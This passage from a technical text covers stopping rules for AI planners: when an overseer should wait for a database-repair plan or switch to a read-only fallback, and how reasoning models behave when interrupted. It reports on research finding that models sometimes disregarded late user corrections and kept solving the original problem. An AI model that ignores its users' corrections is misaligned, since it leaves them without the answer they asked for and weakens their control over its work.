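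These factors apply to time, and their effect on quality depends on the planner. If quality after t minutes is 1 − e^(−2t), a 2-minute run reaches 0.98 and an 8-minute run is barely better. If quality is instead 1 − e^(−0.25t), the 2-minute run reaches 0.39 and the 8-minute run 0.86. The loss is greatest when the answer arrives all at once. Suppose the database planner needs 5 uninterrupted minutes to find a repair. A single run would succeed at minute 5, but under the schedule in the table, the 4-minute run ends without a repair at minute 7 and the next run lasts until minute 15, well after the crash. Restarting also assumes that earlier runs changed nothing, but an agent that deleted log files in its first run cannot start its second from the same state.

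### Performance profiles

A performance profile describes how good the planner's answer is likely to be after a given amount of thinking time. The simplest profile is a curve of average quality. Grass and Zilberstein note that early work used such curves and that later researchers replaced the average with a probability distribution.

An overseer can decide better if it can judge the current plan instead of relying on the average quality of past plans. In an invented record of 100 past searches for a database repair, half had a strong plan after 4 minutes, with a 95 percent chance of working, and half had a weak one, with a 50 percent chance. The average chance was 72.5 percent, but a plan needs more than 80 percent to beat the fallback, read-only mode. An overseer that relied on the average would therefore impose the fallback every time and get a value of 40, before any losses from delay.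 An overseer that could tell strong plans from weak ones would use the strong plans, which are worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85, and impose the fallback otherwise, for an average value of 62.5.

A distribution for each minute still does not show how individual searches progress. Suppose that 10 of the 50 weak plans became strong during the fifth minute and the strong plans did not change. The share of strong plans rose by 10 percentage points, from 50 to 60 percent, but a search with a weak plan had a 20 percent chance of improving and one with a strong plan had no chance. The overseer therefore needs a profile that is conditional on the plan's current quality.

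Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Learning When to Quit*, write this conditional profile as

P(qᵢ₊₁ | qᵢ, tᵢ),

the probability of each quality at the next step, given the present quality and the time spent. They estimate it by counting how often each change occurred in past runs. This works well if two searches with the same quality at the same time have the same prospects. They may not, since one could have been stuck for minutes while the other has just made progress. Including more of the history would separate the two cases, but Sung and colleagues point out that the amount of data needed then grows drastically.

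Quality can also depend on what the planner receives from an earlier step. Zilberstein's conditional profiles give the expected output quality for each combination of computation time and input quality. In the repair system, the same two minutes of planning would produce a better treatment after a good diagnosis than after a poor one.

### Where profiles come from

The most direct method is to run the planner many times and keep records. Grass and Zilberstein built a tool that does this automatically. A programmer supplies a procedure that improves its answer in small steps, a generator of random problems, and a function that scores results. In their example, the procedure sorts a list of 200 items, and the score is the percentage of items in the right order relative to their neighbour. The tool ran 200 trials and stored the results in a table of 20 time intervals by 20 quality levels. The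 tool could then use the table to give the whole distribution of quality at a particular time, such as 1,170 milliseconds.

They then used the sorted lists in a second procedure that chooses as many non-overlapping jobs as possible. The quality of its results was much harder to predict when the lists were poorly sorted. The records are also less reliable if the random problems used to produce them differ from those the system will meet in use. An operator may have few records of real database emergencies, and simulated emergencies may be easier than real ones.

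Many answers take much more computation to score than a list does. Budd and colleagues studied planners whose actions have uncertain results, so measuring a plan's true quality means simulating it many times. They trained a program to decide when to stop such a planner based on features of the problem (such as how often a command to a vehicle fails), the penalty for thinking longer, and some signs of the planner's progress. The program was not given the current plan's quality, and during training the researchers scored a plan only when the program chose to use it. The program thus learned a profile indirectly, from the kinds of problem and progress that tended to go with good plans. It could also switch the planner to a setting that found rougher plans sooner.

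One of the two test worlds was a grid in which a vehicle collects a treasure from the sea floor, with better treasures usually lying deeper. The other was a race track. In both, the vehicle followed a simple default policy, such as heading straight down, in situations the plan did not cover. The researchers tested the method on 1,000 new problems in each world, with a different penalty for thinking in each problem.

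Their program did better than two obvious alternatives. The first estimated the plan's quality from the midpoint between the planner's upper and lower bounds on the plan's cost. Early in a run the bounds were so loose that the estimate was poor, and in the treasure world the program tended to stop too soon. The second evaluated the plan properly at every step, which made thinking take 50 to 100 percent longer, and the program learned to stop almost at once. A rough forecast of quality can therefore be more useful than an accurate measure that takes too long to obtain.

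On the race track, removing the signs of progress barely changed the average cost, because the problem description and the other information were enough. This suggests that an overseer might not need to observe a planner's inner workings. However, Budd and colleagues drew their test problems from the same distribution as the training problems, and an unfamiliar kind of failure in the database could make a learned forecast badly wrong.

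If there are no suitable records, the overseer can try to extrapolate from the current run. Sung and colleagues consider this workable when quality improves smoothly. But the overseer has nothing to extrapolate from until the planner produces its first plan, which took more than one step in almost all of Budd and colleagues' problems. A rule like Lin and colleagues', which predicted the next improvement from the last one, would have predicted no improvement on those problems and stopped the planner immediately.

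Extrapolation can also fail later on, as it can with motion planners, which search for a robot's path around obstacles. Sung and colleagues describe an L-shaped robot in front of a wall with a narrow gap in the middle and a wide one at the top. The planner explores at random, so it tends to find the detour through the wide gap first. It then smooths that route, with smaller and smaller gains. If it later finds a way through the narrow gap, the path suddenly becomes much shorter. Smoothing the old route could not have produced this gain, because the new route passes the obstacle on a different side.

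In 20 runs with the same start and destination, the planner's progress varied widely. The jump can come at different times, and some runs may find the narrow gap first while others may not find it in the time allowed. An overseer watching a single run could easily see the curve flatten and conclude that the planner was finished. Averaging many runs can also hide the jumps, because they come at different times and average out to a gentle slope.

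Sung and colleagues deal with the jumps by learning from related problems. They let the planner run long enough to find what is almost certainly the best path, work out afterwards when it would have been best to stop, and train a program to imitate those decisions. To compare easy and hard problems on one scale, they also need the length of the shortest possible path, which another program estimates from a picture of the obstacles. Searching for a database repair is more like searching for the narrow gap than calculating e, so several minutes without progress may mean that the planner has failed or that it is about to find the answer.

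### Interrupting language models

Software can stop a language model after any token of its reasoning, but the model may not have a usable answer at that point. To test this, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, recorded a model's full reasoning on a problem. They then kept only the first 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of it, inserted a message, and let the model continue from there.

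The main tests used the open models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. Further tests covered the larger GPT-OSS-120B, Nemotron-3-Nano, two Llama models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, and other sizes of Qwen3. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and also included programming tasks. GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average for one of the programming tasks, which left ample time to interrupt its reasoning.

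In a hard stop, the inserted message ended the reasoning and the model had to answer. The models then behaved almost like anytime algorithms, and their accuracy generally rose with the share of the reasoning they had completed. Magistral was a partial exception. On some tasks, a late stop gave slightly better results than no stop.

The benefit of more time depended on the problem's difficulty. Wu and colleagues used the length of the uninterrupted reasoning as a rough measure of difficulty and compared problems that took similar amounts of reasoning. For three of the models, hard stops had almost no effect on the easiest competition problems. On the hardest ones, accuracy was low with or without a stop. Most of the loss in accuracy was on problems of medium difficulty. A single average curve for a language model would therefore mislead an overseer about most individual problems, and a profile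 that accounts for the problem's features should do better.

When the software cut off reasoning early on difficult problems, the models sometimes kept reasoning in their answers, which could then be ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In a stricter version of the test, the message also forced the model to begin its answer in the required format. This shortened the answers to mathematics problems but lowered accuracy. It had little effect on programming tasks, where the models continued to reason in code comments.

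Because of leakage, an overseer that ends the reasoning at minute 8 might not get a usable answer until minute 9 or later. Accuracy measured against thinking time alone also overstates how well a model does after an early stop, because it leaves out the reasoning that continues after the stop. A program that reads the first answer it finds may record one that the model later changes. After a strict stop on an arithmetic problem, for example, Qwen3-1.7B gave the answer 12, then explained its working and arrived at 24.

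#### Requests to hurry

An overseer could also ask the planner to hurry and let it decide how to finish. Wu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning, written as if by the model itself, saying that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally cut their reasoning short, while Magistral changed little. On easy problems, accuracy stayed close to normal. When the request came 90 percent of the way through the reasoning, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they spent tokens responding to the request.

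On difficult problems, the request could lower accuracy by as much as 30 percent. Most of the loss came from what the researchers call panic, in which the model stops reasoning before using 1 percent of the space it has left. In the tests at the 30 percent point, panic caused more than 90 percent of the new errors. The share of runs in which GPT-OSS-20B panicked was as follows.

| Reasoning completed before the request | Competition mathematics | Programming |
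|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

In one of the failures, GPT-OSS was calculating the chance that a lottery player had won the top prize, given that the player had won something. It had already found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize. The only remaining step was to divide 1/210 by 115/210, which gives 1/115. After the request to hurry, it set up this division correctly but wrote 1/105 as the result. A few more tokens of checking would probably have caught the mistake.

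Larger models did not necessarily cope better. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model panicked in 52.8 percent of cases and the 20-billion-parameter version in 30.7 percent, although the larger model leaked less reasoning into its answers. The models' instructions had said at the outset that the user might interrupt and ask for a faster answer, so an operator cannot assume that such a warning will make a planner respond sensibly to time pressure.

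When an overseer asks a model to hurry, the model still decides how much more to think, so it is uncertain when it will answer. A hard stop fixes when the separate reasoning ends. Neither method guarantees an answer by a given time, so the overseer would still need to set a limit on the answer itself and impose the fallback once that limit is reached.

Wu and colleagues also interrupted models with corrections to the problem. Late corrections reduced accuracy by up to 60 percent. Models often treated the correction as doubtful and kept working on the original problem. Adding a sentence confirming that the correction came from the user fixed this on the easier mathematics problems but helped less on the harder ones.

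#### What the interruption tests leave open

The tests required reading and editing a model's reasoning while it ran, which companies that sell closed models do not allow through their APIs. Wu and colleagues instead switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and asked it to write out its thinking in its answer. The model showed the same kinds of failure, but it performed far below its usual level in this mode, so the result is weak evidence of how closed models behave when their native reasoning is interrupted.

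The study also did not include agents that use tools over many steps. Wu and colleagues expect the findings to carry over, but agents add complications that mathematics problems don't have. When an agent is stopped, it may be waiting for a command to finish or have moved only half of a table to another disk. Its answer then includes the state of the database as well as the text it has written.

The study also set its stopping points as percentages of finished runs. An overseer does not know how long a run will be, so it cannot tell whether the planner is 30 or 90 percent of the way through. Grouping the results by the absolute length of the reasoning gave the same general picture, so the percentages probably did not distort the main findings. However, this grouping does not help an overseer place a single run on the curve.

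Most importantly, these tests measured accuracy against an answer key. A deployed language model has no answer key, nor an error bound like the one for the series that gives e. Its answers may improve steadily on average even if no one can measure the quality of the current one. The model's overseer, much like Budd and colleagues' program, must infer quality from the problem and from indirect signs of progress.

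### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

When time and compute don't matter, more thinking never lowers an ideal agent's expected outcome, because the agent can ignore any result that doesn't help. But a language model can do worse after more thinking even then, since it may abandon a correct answer and can't reliably recognise that the earlier one was better.

The evidence that longer reasoning improves accuracy is mixed. Wu and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy, and they mostly found the same when they imposed hard stops themselves. Magistral's gains from late stops were slight. *When More Thinking Hurts* provides stronger evidence of harm, having measured a loss of accuracy late in one model's reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to be useful only up to some length, at least for some models, but a limit measured for one model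 and one kind of problem may be wrong for others.

Comparing different problems is a poor way to tell whether longer thinking makes answers worse. Models reason longer on hard problems and also fail more often on them, so long reasoning would correlate with wrong answers even if every additional token helped. Researchers have to vary the length of reasoning on the same problem, for example by interrupting a run at several points.

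Missing information is one identifiable cause of useless thinking. Wu and colleagues describe work by Fan and others (2025), who removed a necessary fact from each question in a set. The models wrote two to four times as many tokens as usual trying to answer questions that no longer had a solution. They often flagged early on that something might be missing but were not confident enough to stop. If the database planner cannot see which program is filling the disk, it might do the same. The overseer would then do better to supply the missing fact or impose the fallback than to grant more time.

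### Training for any cutoff

Shorter reasoning does not by itself make a model easier to interrupt. Wu and colleagues combined Qwen3-8B with Chain of Draft, a method that makes a model write its reasoning very compactly. After a hard stop at the 30 percent point, its answers to programming problems were more than six times as long as without a stop. When asked to hurry on competition problems, it panicked in 13.1 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent without Chain of Draft. Compact reasoning may leave the model less text to build an answer from, but the study did not test this.

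A more direct approach would be to interrupt the model during training. Wu and colleagues propose this as a next step, with rewards for correct answers and penalties for leakage and panic. Training usually rewards only the final answer, which does not encourage a model to have a reasonable answer ready halfway through. If training instead stopped each run at a random point and scored the model's answer at that point, the reward would reflect accuracy across all the cutoffs. SLPO, described earlier, uses similar checks to teach a model when to stop by itself, but an overseer needs good answers at moments the model did not choose.

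The designers would also have to decide how often each cutoff occurs in training. If most cutoffs are early, the model may learn to stop at the first plausible repair and miss a better one that takes seven minutes to find. A model that always has an answer ready must also use some of its tokens on provisional answers, much as the doubling schedule uses time on runs whose results it later discards.

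## When to stop waiting for the planner

The stopping rule is easiest to derive for a planner that has nothing to show until it finishes. Suppose the agent is still searching for a database repair, and the overseer must decide whether to give it one more minute. Let h be the planner's completion rate, the chance that a search still running will finish in the next minute. Let R be the value of a repair, F the value of the fallback and c the cost of a minute's delay. If the overseer waits a minute and then imposes the fallback unless a repair has turned up, the expected value is

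hR + (1 − h)F − c.

Imposing the fallback now is worth F, so the extra minute pays if

h(R − F) > c.

In this example, a repair is worth 100, read-only mode is worth 40, and each minute of waiting loses 3. Waiting another minute is therefore justified only if the completion rate is above 3/(100 − 40), or 5 percent per minute. The rule leaves out losses from earlier minutes because no choice can recover them. It depends on the fallback still working a minute later, which is true here until minute 8.

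A better fallback makes waiting less attractive, so engineers who improve one should expect the overseer to use it sooner. If read-only mode were worth 70, a repair would add only 30 and the threshold completion rate would double to 10 percent. The threshold also rises if the database might crash early. With the original fallback and a 1 percent chance of a crash during the minute, it would be about 9 percent.

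The completion rate is the share of searches still running at the start of a minute that finish during that minute. If 20 of 100 past searches finished in the first minute and 10 in the second, the rate for the second minute is 10 out of 80, or 12.5 percent. An overseer that divided by all 100 searches would get 10 percent and underestimate the planner's chance of finishing, and the error would grow as more searches finished.

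### Two searches for a repair

In the first search, the planner usually finds a repair quickly or not at all.

| Minute | Completion rate | Gain from waiting through this minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 12% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 7% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4% | −0.6 |
| 5 | 3% | −1.2 |

The overseer should wait three minutes, then impose the fallback if the planner has not found a repair. This policy has an expected value of 53.2 at the outset, compared with 40 for an immediate fallback, even though the planner fails to find a repair in time in about 65 percent of cases. Waiting through minute 5 would reduce the expected value to 52.1. If the fallback were worth 70, the overseer should stop waiting after minute 2.

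In the second search, the planner spends three minutes gathering information before it can propose much. Its completion rates in successive minutes are 2, 2, 2, 30 and then 0 percent. Waiting through the first minute brings an expected gain of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 and a loss of 3, so under the one-step rule the overseer imposes the fallback at once. We can check whether that is right by working backward from the end of minute 4, when further waiting is pointless.

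| Minutes elapsed without a repair | Value of the best policy from here |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40 (impose the fallback) |
| 3 | 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 40 − 3 = 55 |
| 2 | 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 55 − 3 = 52.9 |
| 1 | 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 52.9 − 3 = 50.8 |
| 0 | 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 50.8 − 3 = 48.8 |

Waiting is worth about 8.8 more than an immediate fallback. Each of the first three minutes loses value on its own, but the overseer has to wait through them to reach the fourth.

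The same backward calculation appears in *Learning When to Think* (2026), for agents that can refine a decision in several steps before acting. If W_d is the value of acting after d steps, c the cost of a step and F_d the best value still attainable, then

F_d = max(W_d, F_{d+1} − c).

The agent should compare acting now with the best continuation, which may lie many steps ahead.

The decision therefore depends on forecasting the completion rate several minutes ahead. In the second search, waiting is worthwhile only if the rate in minute 4 is above about 14 percent. If the expected burst never came and the rate stayed at 2 percent, four minutes of waiting would lose 7 units. The overseer should wait if it thinks the chance of a burst is above about 44 percent. A better fallback can reverse the decision here too. If read-only mode were worth 70, waiting would be worth 68.6, so the overseer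 should stop at once.

### When one step of lookahead is enough

With accurate forecasts, the one-step rule can stop too early, but it never waits too long. It continues only if the next minute is expected to do more good than the delay does harm, so waiting that minute and then stopping is already better than stopping now. It can stop too early because it ignores later minutes, which may be worth more than the next one.

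Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, proved that the one-step rule is optimal under two conditions. The calculation must take negligible time, and once another step has stopped being worthwhile, it must never become worthwhile again. Diminishing returns satisfy the second condition, as long as the loss from waiting for each further step never shrinks. The first search meets this condition because its completion rate drops below 5 percent and stays there, but the second doesn't, because its rate starts below 5 percent and later rises above it.

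Hansen and Zilberstein considered the conditions common enough to cover many applications, but they described an exception, a method for calculating probabilities that Horvitz and Breese had studied. Its expected improvement was flat at first but substantial after several more steps, so a one-step rule would stop it too early.

Tasks with several stages are a more general exception. *Learning a Decision Rule for Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* (Hansen and Cohen, 1992) models a task as a number of units of work, with some chance of completing one unit in each time step. Finishing before the deadline earns a reward, and the program can abandon the task at any time. In the paper's example, the chance is one half, the reward is 100 and each step carries a penalty of 1. Suppose two units and two steps remain. The next step cannot finish the task, so a program using a one-step rule would see only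 the penalty and give up. But the task still has a one in four chance of success, and continuing has an expected value of 23.5. A one-step rule could also stop an agent too early when it must diagnose a fault, write a repair and test it, unless the overseer gives it some credit for finishing each stage.

Hansen and Cohen computed the best decision for every combination of time and work remaining, starting from the deadline. The resulting boundary closely resembled one that the developers of Phoenix, an earlier planner, had drawn by trial and error. In the example, a task with 50 units left was not worth starting, no matter how distant the deadline, because it would take 100 steps on average and use up the whole reward.

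Hansen and Cohen also showed that a program could learn the rule from experience without knowing the probabilities. But it learned only from tasks that it continued, so a rule that abandoned tasks too early would never be corrected. They therefore made the program occasionally continue a task it would otherwise have abandoned. An overseer faces the same problem, because imposing the fallback prevents it from seeing whether the planner was about to succeed. Operators could recover some of that information by letting the stopped planner finish on a copy of the system.

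### Choosing among three options

If the planner already has a usable plan, the overseer can use it, impose the fallback or wait. Hansen and Cohen suggested treating each recovery action as a separate option with its own chances and costs, and taking whichever option has the highest expected value. For the database, a plan with probability q of working is worth 100q − 200(1 − q). Let S(q) be the larger of this number and the fallback's 40. The value of having a plan of quality q at minute t is then

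V(q, t) = max{ S(q), Σ P(q′ | q, t) V(q′, t + 1) − 3 }.

The second term averages over the plans the planner may have a minute later, assuming that the overseer chooses well from then on.

In the invented record of past searches from the previous section, strong plans, worth 85, did not improve during the fifth minute, so an overseer that has one should use it. Weak plans, worth less than the fallback's 40, had a 20 percent chance of becoming strong. With a weak plan, waiting one more minute and then using the better of the plan and the fallback is worth 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 40 − 3 = 46, so the overseer should wait. If the chance of improvement then fell to 5 percent and stayed there, the overseer should impose the fallback.

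Once the current plan is better than the fallback, more thinking is justified only if it is expected to do better than acting on that plan. If the plan is weak, the overseer would otherwise use the fallback, worth 40, so another minute is justified if the plan has at least about a 7 percent chance of becoming strong. A plan with an 85 percent chance of working is worth 55, more than the fallback, so it needs a 10 percent chance of becoming strong to justify another minute.

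Hansen and Zilberstein solved this kind of problem for a planner without a separate fallback, so stopping always meant using the current answer. Their method, dynamic programming, starts at the last time step and works backward, considering every quality level at each step. With m quality levels and n time steps, the number of operations is proportional to m²n. A table of 20 quality levels and 20 time steps, like the one Grass and Zilberstein's tool produced, needs about 8,000 operations, which engineers can run in advance. The same method works with a fallback, though the value of stopping changes.

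The result is optimal if the planner's chances of improving its answer depend only on the answer's current quality, the table of probabilities is correct, and checking progress takes no time or computation.

### The cost of checking progress

Checking may slow the planner down or take up an engineer's time. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore extended the calculation to include a fixed cost, C, for each check. At each check, the overseer now chooses how long to let the planner run next, Δt, and whether to check again at the end of that period or simply act on whatever answer is then available. If U is the value of acting on an answer at a given time, the two choices are worth

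- Σ P(q′ | q, Δt) U(q′, t + Δt) without another check;
- Σ P(q′ | q, Δt) V(q′, t + Δt) − C with another check.

The overseer picks the period and the choice with the highest value. The overseer can then check a few times at well-chosen moments instead of constantly or never.

In the second database search, suppose the overseer can tell that a repair is finished only by checking, and each check subtracts 2 from the value of waiting. Checking every minute would reduce that value from 48.8 to 41.1, barely more than the value of the immediate fallback. Checking only once, at the end of minute 4, would reduce it to 46.5. The overseer would occasionally discover a repair late, but would avoid three checks that would rarely find anything. If each check subtracted 9, as much as three minutes of delay, even one would make waiting worse than the immediate fallback.

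### How much lookahead gains in practice

*Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) compares one-step and lookahead rules on real planning programs. A planner and an overseer ran side by side. About every tenth of a second, the overseer checked the planner's answer and decided whether to stop the planner. An answer's value rose in proportion to its quality, and the loss from delay grew exponentially. The researchers chose the rates so that neither stopping at once nor running to the end was an obvious choice.

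The study compared two ways to forecast the planner's progress. The existing method used stored performance profiles from earlier runs. The new method fitted a curve to the planner's progress on the current problem and extended it. The one-step version let the planner continue if its next answer was expected to be worth more than its current one, after subtracting the loss from delay. The lookahead version let it continue if any later answer on the projected curve met that test.

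The clearest results came from the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start. The planner began with one route and improved it by swapping parts. The table gives the average percentage of utility lost over 50 problems of each size.

| Cities | One-step, stored profile | One-step, current run | Lookahead, stored profile | Lookahead, current run |
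|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.8 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 46.5 | 19.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 70 | 54.4 | 29.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 80 | 57.5 | 35.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 55.6 | 37.4 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The one-step rules lost 14 to 57 percent, while the lookahead rules lost 1 to 4 percent. Svegliato and colleagues explain that a planner often goes through periods of little or no improvement, when a one-step rule may stop too soon. On these problems, looking ahead mattered much more than the source of the forecasts.

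The gap was smaller on scheduling and assignment problems. When the planner scheduled jobs on machines, lookahead rules achieved about 4 to 14 percent more utility than one-step rules. When it assigned facilities to locations, the difference was about 2 percent. These percentages are not directly comparable with the routing figures, because they compare two rules with each other, while the routing figures measure losses from the best possible result.

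A fourth test used a planner that made a robot's path gradually safer. Its improvements shrank steadily, the condition in which a one-step rule should do well. With forecasts from the current run, one-step rules scored 85.6, 86.7 and 84.6 on three maps, and lookahead rules scored 88.4, 87.9 and 86.7. The source of the forecasts mattered more here than the choice of rule. Lookahead with stored profiles scored 79.1, 56.0 and 70.8, worse than the one-step rule with current-run forecasts.

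That result is consistent with Hansen and Zilberstein's proof, which assumes that the stored profile is correct. A profile averages over many problems, sorts time and quality into a few bins, and depends on the processor and memory available when the engineers made it. Forecasts from the current run avoid these weaknesses. In the routing tests, their error started below 21 percent and ended below 7 percent.

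The routing program could measure its progress with little computation by comparing its route's length with a lower bound on the length of the shortest route. The database planner may provide nothing to extrapolate from, so this method would miss the burst in minute 4 of the second search.

A simple stopping rule can be good enough for a planner that improves quickly and then stalls. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) tests a rule that ends planning when the average estimated cost of the best candidate plans stops falling. On three control tasks, the rule used less than the maximum amount of planning and succeeded nearly as often as planning for the best fixed amount. But it relied on the planner's own cost estimate, and on some tasks lowering that estimate further made success less likely.

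### Controllers that choose between reacting and planning

Researchers can train a controller by trial and error instead of calculating a stopping rule from known probabilities. Labiosa and Hanna (2026) did this in *When to Plan* for an agent that could either react immediately or stop to plan. Its reactions came from four neural networks trained to imitate the planner on familiar tasks. The planner produced good actions everywhere, but each step of a plan took half a unit of time to compute, in addition to the one unit that every action took.

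The controller could choose a reaction or a short, medium or long plan. Its inputs were the reactive networks' uncertainty, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and a short history of these three. They did not include the task itself, because an unfamiliar task might confuse the controller as much as it confused the reactive networks. Half of the 20 tasks in each environment were unfamiliar to those networks. The average total time for planning and acting was as follows (lower is better).

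| Environment | Learned controller | Best fixed strategy | Always react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes onto targets | 24.3 | 44.7 | 133.0 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 | 135.2 |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 | 132.4 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 19.3 | 24.5 | 56.2 |
| Moving freely to a goal | 39.6 | 41.2 | 140.8 |

The controller did best in all five environments, with the largest gains on the box and robot-arm tasks. A bad push could leave a box permanently stuck in a corner, so the controller had to recognise when a quick reaction was risky. Removing the uncertainty score tripled the time needed for the box task, and removing the history increased it more than fourfold. The door and maze results changed much less, and in the maze the controller did about as well without the history.

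When Labiosa and Hanna increased the penalty for planning, the controller planned less often but kept roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans. When the reactive networks could already handle all the tasks, the controller stopped planning altogether. This matches the stopping rule, because a larger penalty or a better default leaves less to gain from planning.

All the competing strategies made the same choice every time, so the results do not show how the controller would compare with a simple rule such as "plan when uncertainty is above a set level". The planner had a perfect model of the environment, the environment did not change while the agent planned, and the agent could not interrupt a plan once it had started. The reactive networks are also a poor stand-in for a safety fallback, because they did worst on unfamiliar tasks, where an overseer would most need a fallback.

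*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that plan while the game or its clock keeps running. The planner simulated possible moves, and more simulations generally produced better ones. The researchers froze the planner and trained a small "gate" network to choose how long it should search before each decision. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate chose between one and four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. During the search, a fast "reflex" version of the planner, which took about two milliseconds, controlled the game. In the board games Hex and Go, the position stayed the same while the agent searched, but its clock ran down.

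The gate's inputs were the game, some of the planner's internal features and the planner's estimate of how well the game was going. In Hex and Go, they also included the remaining time. Running the gate took a tiny fraction of the time a search took, so deciding how long to search caused little delay. The gate beat every fixed search time, with 100 games played for each comparison.

| Game | Learned gate | Best alternative |
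|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,370 | 2,149 |
| Tetris | 45.6 | 27.6 |
| Snake | 16.5 | 14.9 |
| Hex (expected score) | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Go (expected score) | 0.59 | 0.51 |

In Hex and Go, the alternatives included two simple heuristics. One always searched for as long as possible, and the other concentrated its time in the middle of the game. When time ran out, the reflex policy took over. Muppidi and colleagues chose this rule because the task was too easy when the agent only had to avoid running out of time.

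In Tetris, the gate searched longer on crowded boards, which fits the paper's claim that it planned more deeply in dangerous situations. The Pac-Man results do not fit that claim, because the gate reacted quickly when a ghost was close and searched longest when the nearest ghost was far away. Danger can make delay more harmful as well as make a good move more valuable, so an overseer cannot simply allow more thinking whenever the stakes are high.

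The researchers also ran the first three games on one graphics processor and the planner on another, so that thinking took real time. They tried three types of processor and five game speeds. At nine frames per second, scores stayed close to those in simulation. The fastest processor rarely missed a deadline, but the slowest had trouble meeting them at the highest speeds. Results also depended on which trained version of the planner the gate controlled. *Finding the Time to Think* assumes that the planner can simulate the game perfectly and that engineers know how long each search will take. The gate also set the length of each search in advance and, unlike an overseer that watches progress, could not change it midway.

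### Steering a language model's reasoning

A controller can reconsider whether to stop a language model after each piece of its reasoning. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, built such a controller for agents that act repeatedly. They recorded a model's reasoning before each action, asked the model for an action after every 16 tokens, and noted whether that action matched the one it chose after finishing its reasoning. They then trained a small separate model to stop the reasoning when the action was unlikely to change.

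Each additional checkpoint multiplied the reward for a matching action by a factor γ, slightly below 1. If ρ is the probability of a match, waiting from checkpoint t₁ to t₂ is worthwhile when

(log ρ₂ − log ρ₁) / (t₂ − t₁) ≥ −log γ.

With γ at 0.99, the probability of a match must rise by about 1 percent of its current level per checkpoint to justify waiting. Training covered all possible stopping points, so the controller could learn to wait through a stretch with no progress.

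On simulated online shopping tasks, the controller reduced Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning from 5,945 to 3,464 tokens per task, while the success rate barely changed, from 43.0 to 42.8 percent. A fixed limit that used about as many tokens succeeded 39.0 percent of the time. The controller had no such advantage on simulated science tasks, where it succeeded 49.2 percent of the time with about 21,700 tokens. One of the simpler fixed limits reached 50.1 percent with about 12,600, though the margins of error on the success rates overlap. The training target also treats the model's final choice as correct, so the controller learns to preserve the model's mistakes as well as its good decisions.

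Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) report in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that stopping has only a limited effect on accuracy. They distinguish the chance that the model's current answer is right from the chance that its final answer will be right. An overseer needs both numbers, because a 90 percent chance of eventual success is no reason to wait if the current answer already has a 90 percent chance of being right. In their tests on mathematics problems, even an ideal stopping rule would have raised accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 points for one with 7 billion, so most of the benefit of stopping such models must come from saving time.

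The controller in *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters, could do more than stop the reasoning. At the end of a paragraph of reasoning, it could let the reasoner continue, or prompt it to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or conclude. The reasoner did not change. In training, the reward was −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being shorter than other correct answers to the same problem.

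The researchers trained the controller with a 7-billion-parameter reasoner from the DeepSeek-R1 series. On three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions, average accuracy rose from 53.3 to 59.0 percent, and the reasoner generated 47 percent fewer tokens. With Qwen3-14B, which was not used in training, the same controller raised accuracy from 71.0 to 74.1 percent and cut tokens by 54 percent. With a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it cut tokens by 46 percent but did not improve accuracy. The token counts exclude the controller's own work, but Wen and colleagues report that total response time also fell substantially.

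The paper compares the controller with 11 other methods, including fixed budgets, rules that stop when the model seems confident, and models trained to reason more briefly. Some saved more tokens than the controller but lost much more accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the DeepSeek reasoner scored 85.2 percent by itself and 88.0 percent with the trained controller. All five larger general-purpose models tested in the controller's role lowered its score, and GPT-5.6-Luna brought it down to 76.4 percent. Several of them cut reasoning short too often on difficult problems, so an operator cannot assume that a more capable model will be a better overseer.

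The controller was also sensitive to its reward. When Wen and colleagues doubled the maximum bonus for brevity, accuracy on the AIME competition problems fell from 56.7 to 30.7 percent, below the 50.0 percent the reasoner achieved alone. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so small differences there mean little, but this drop is large, and accuracy also fell on the other four problem sets.

MetaCtrl penalizes every wrong answer equally, regardless of length, so its reward gives no credit for abandoning a hopeless problem early. For the database, giving up after three minutes is worth six units more than giving up after five. An overseer with a fallback would need a reward that includes both this difference and the fallback's value.

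## The last moment at which the fallback still works

The rule for granting the planner another minute assumes that the fallback will still work when the minute is over. The latest safe switch is the last moment at which the fallback can begin and still do its job:

latest safe switch = deadline − time the fallback takes − margin for uncertainty.

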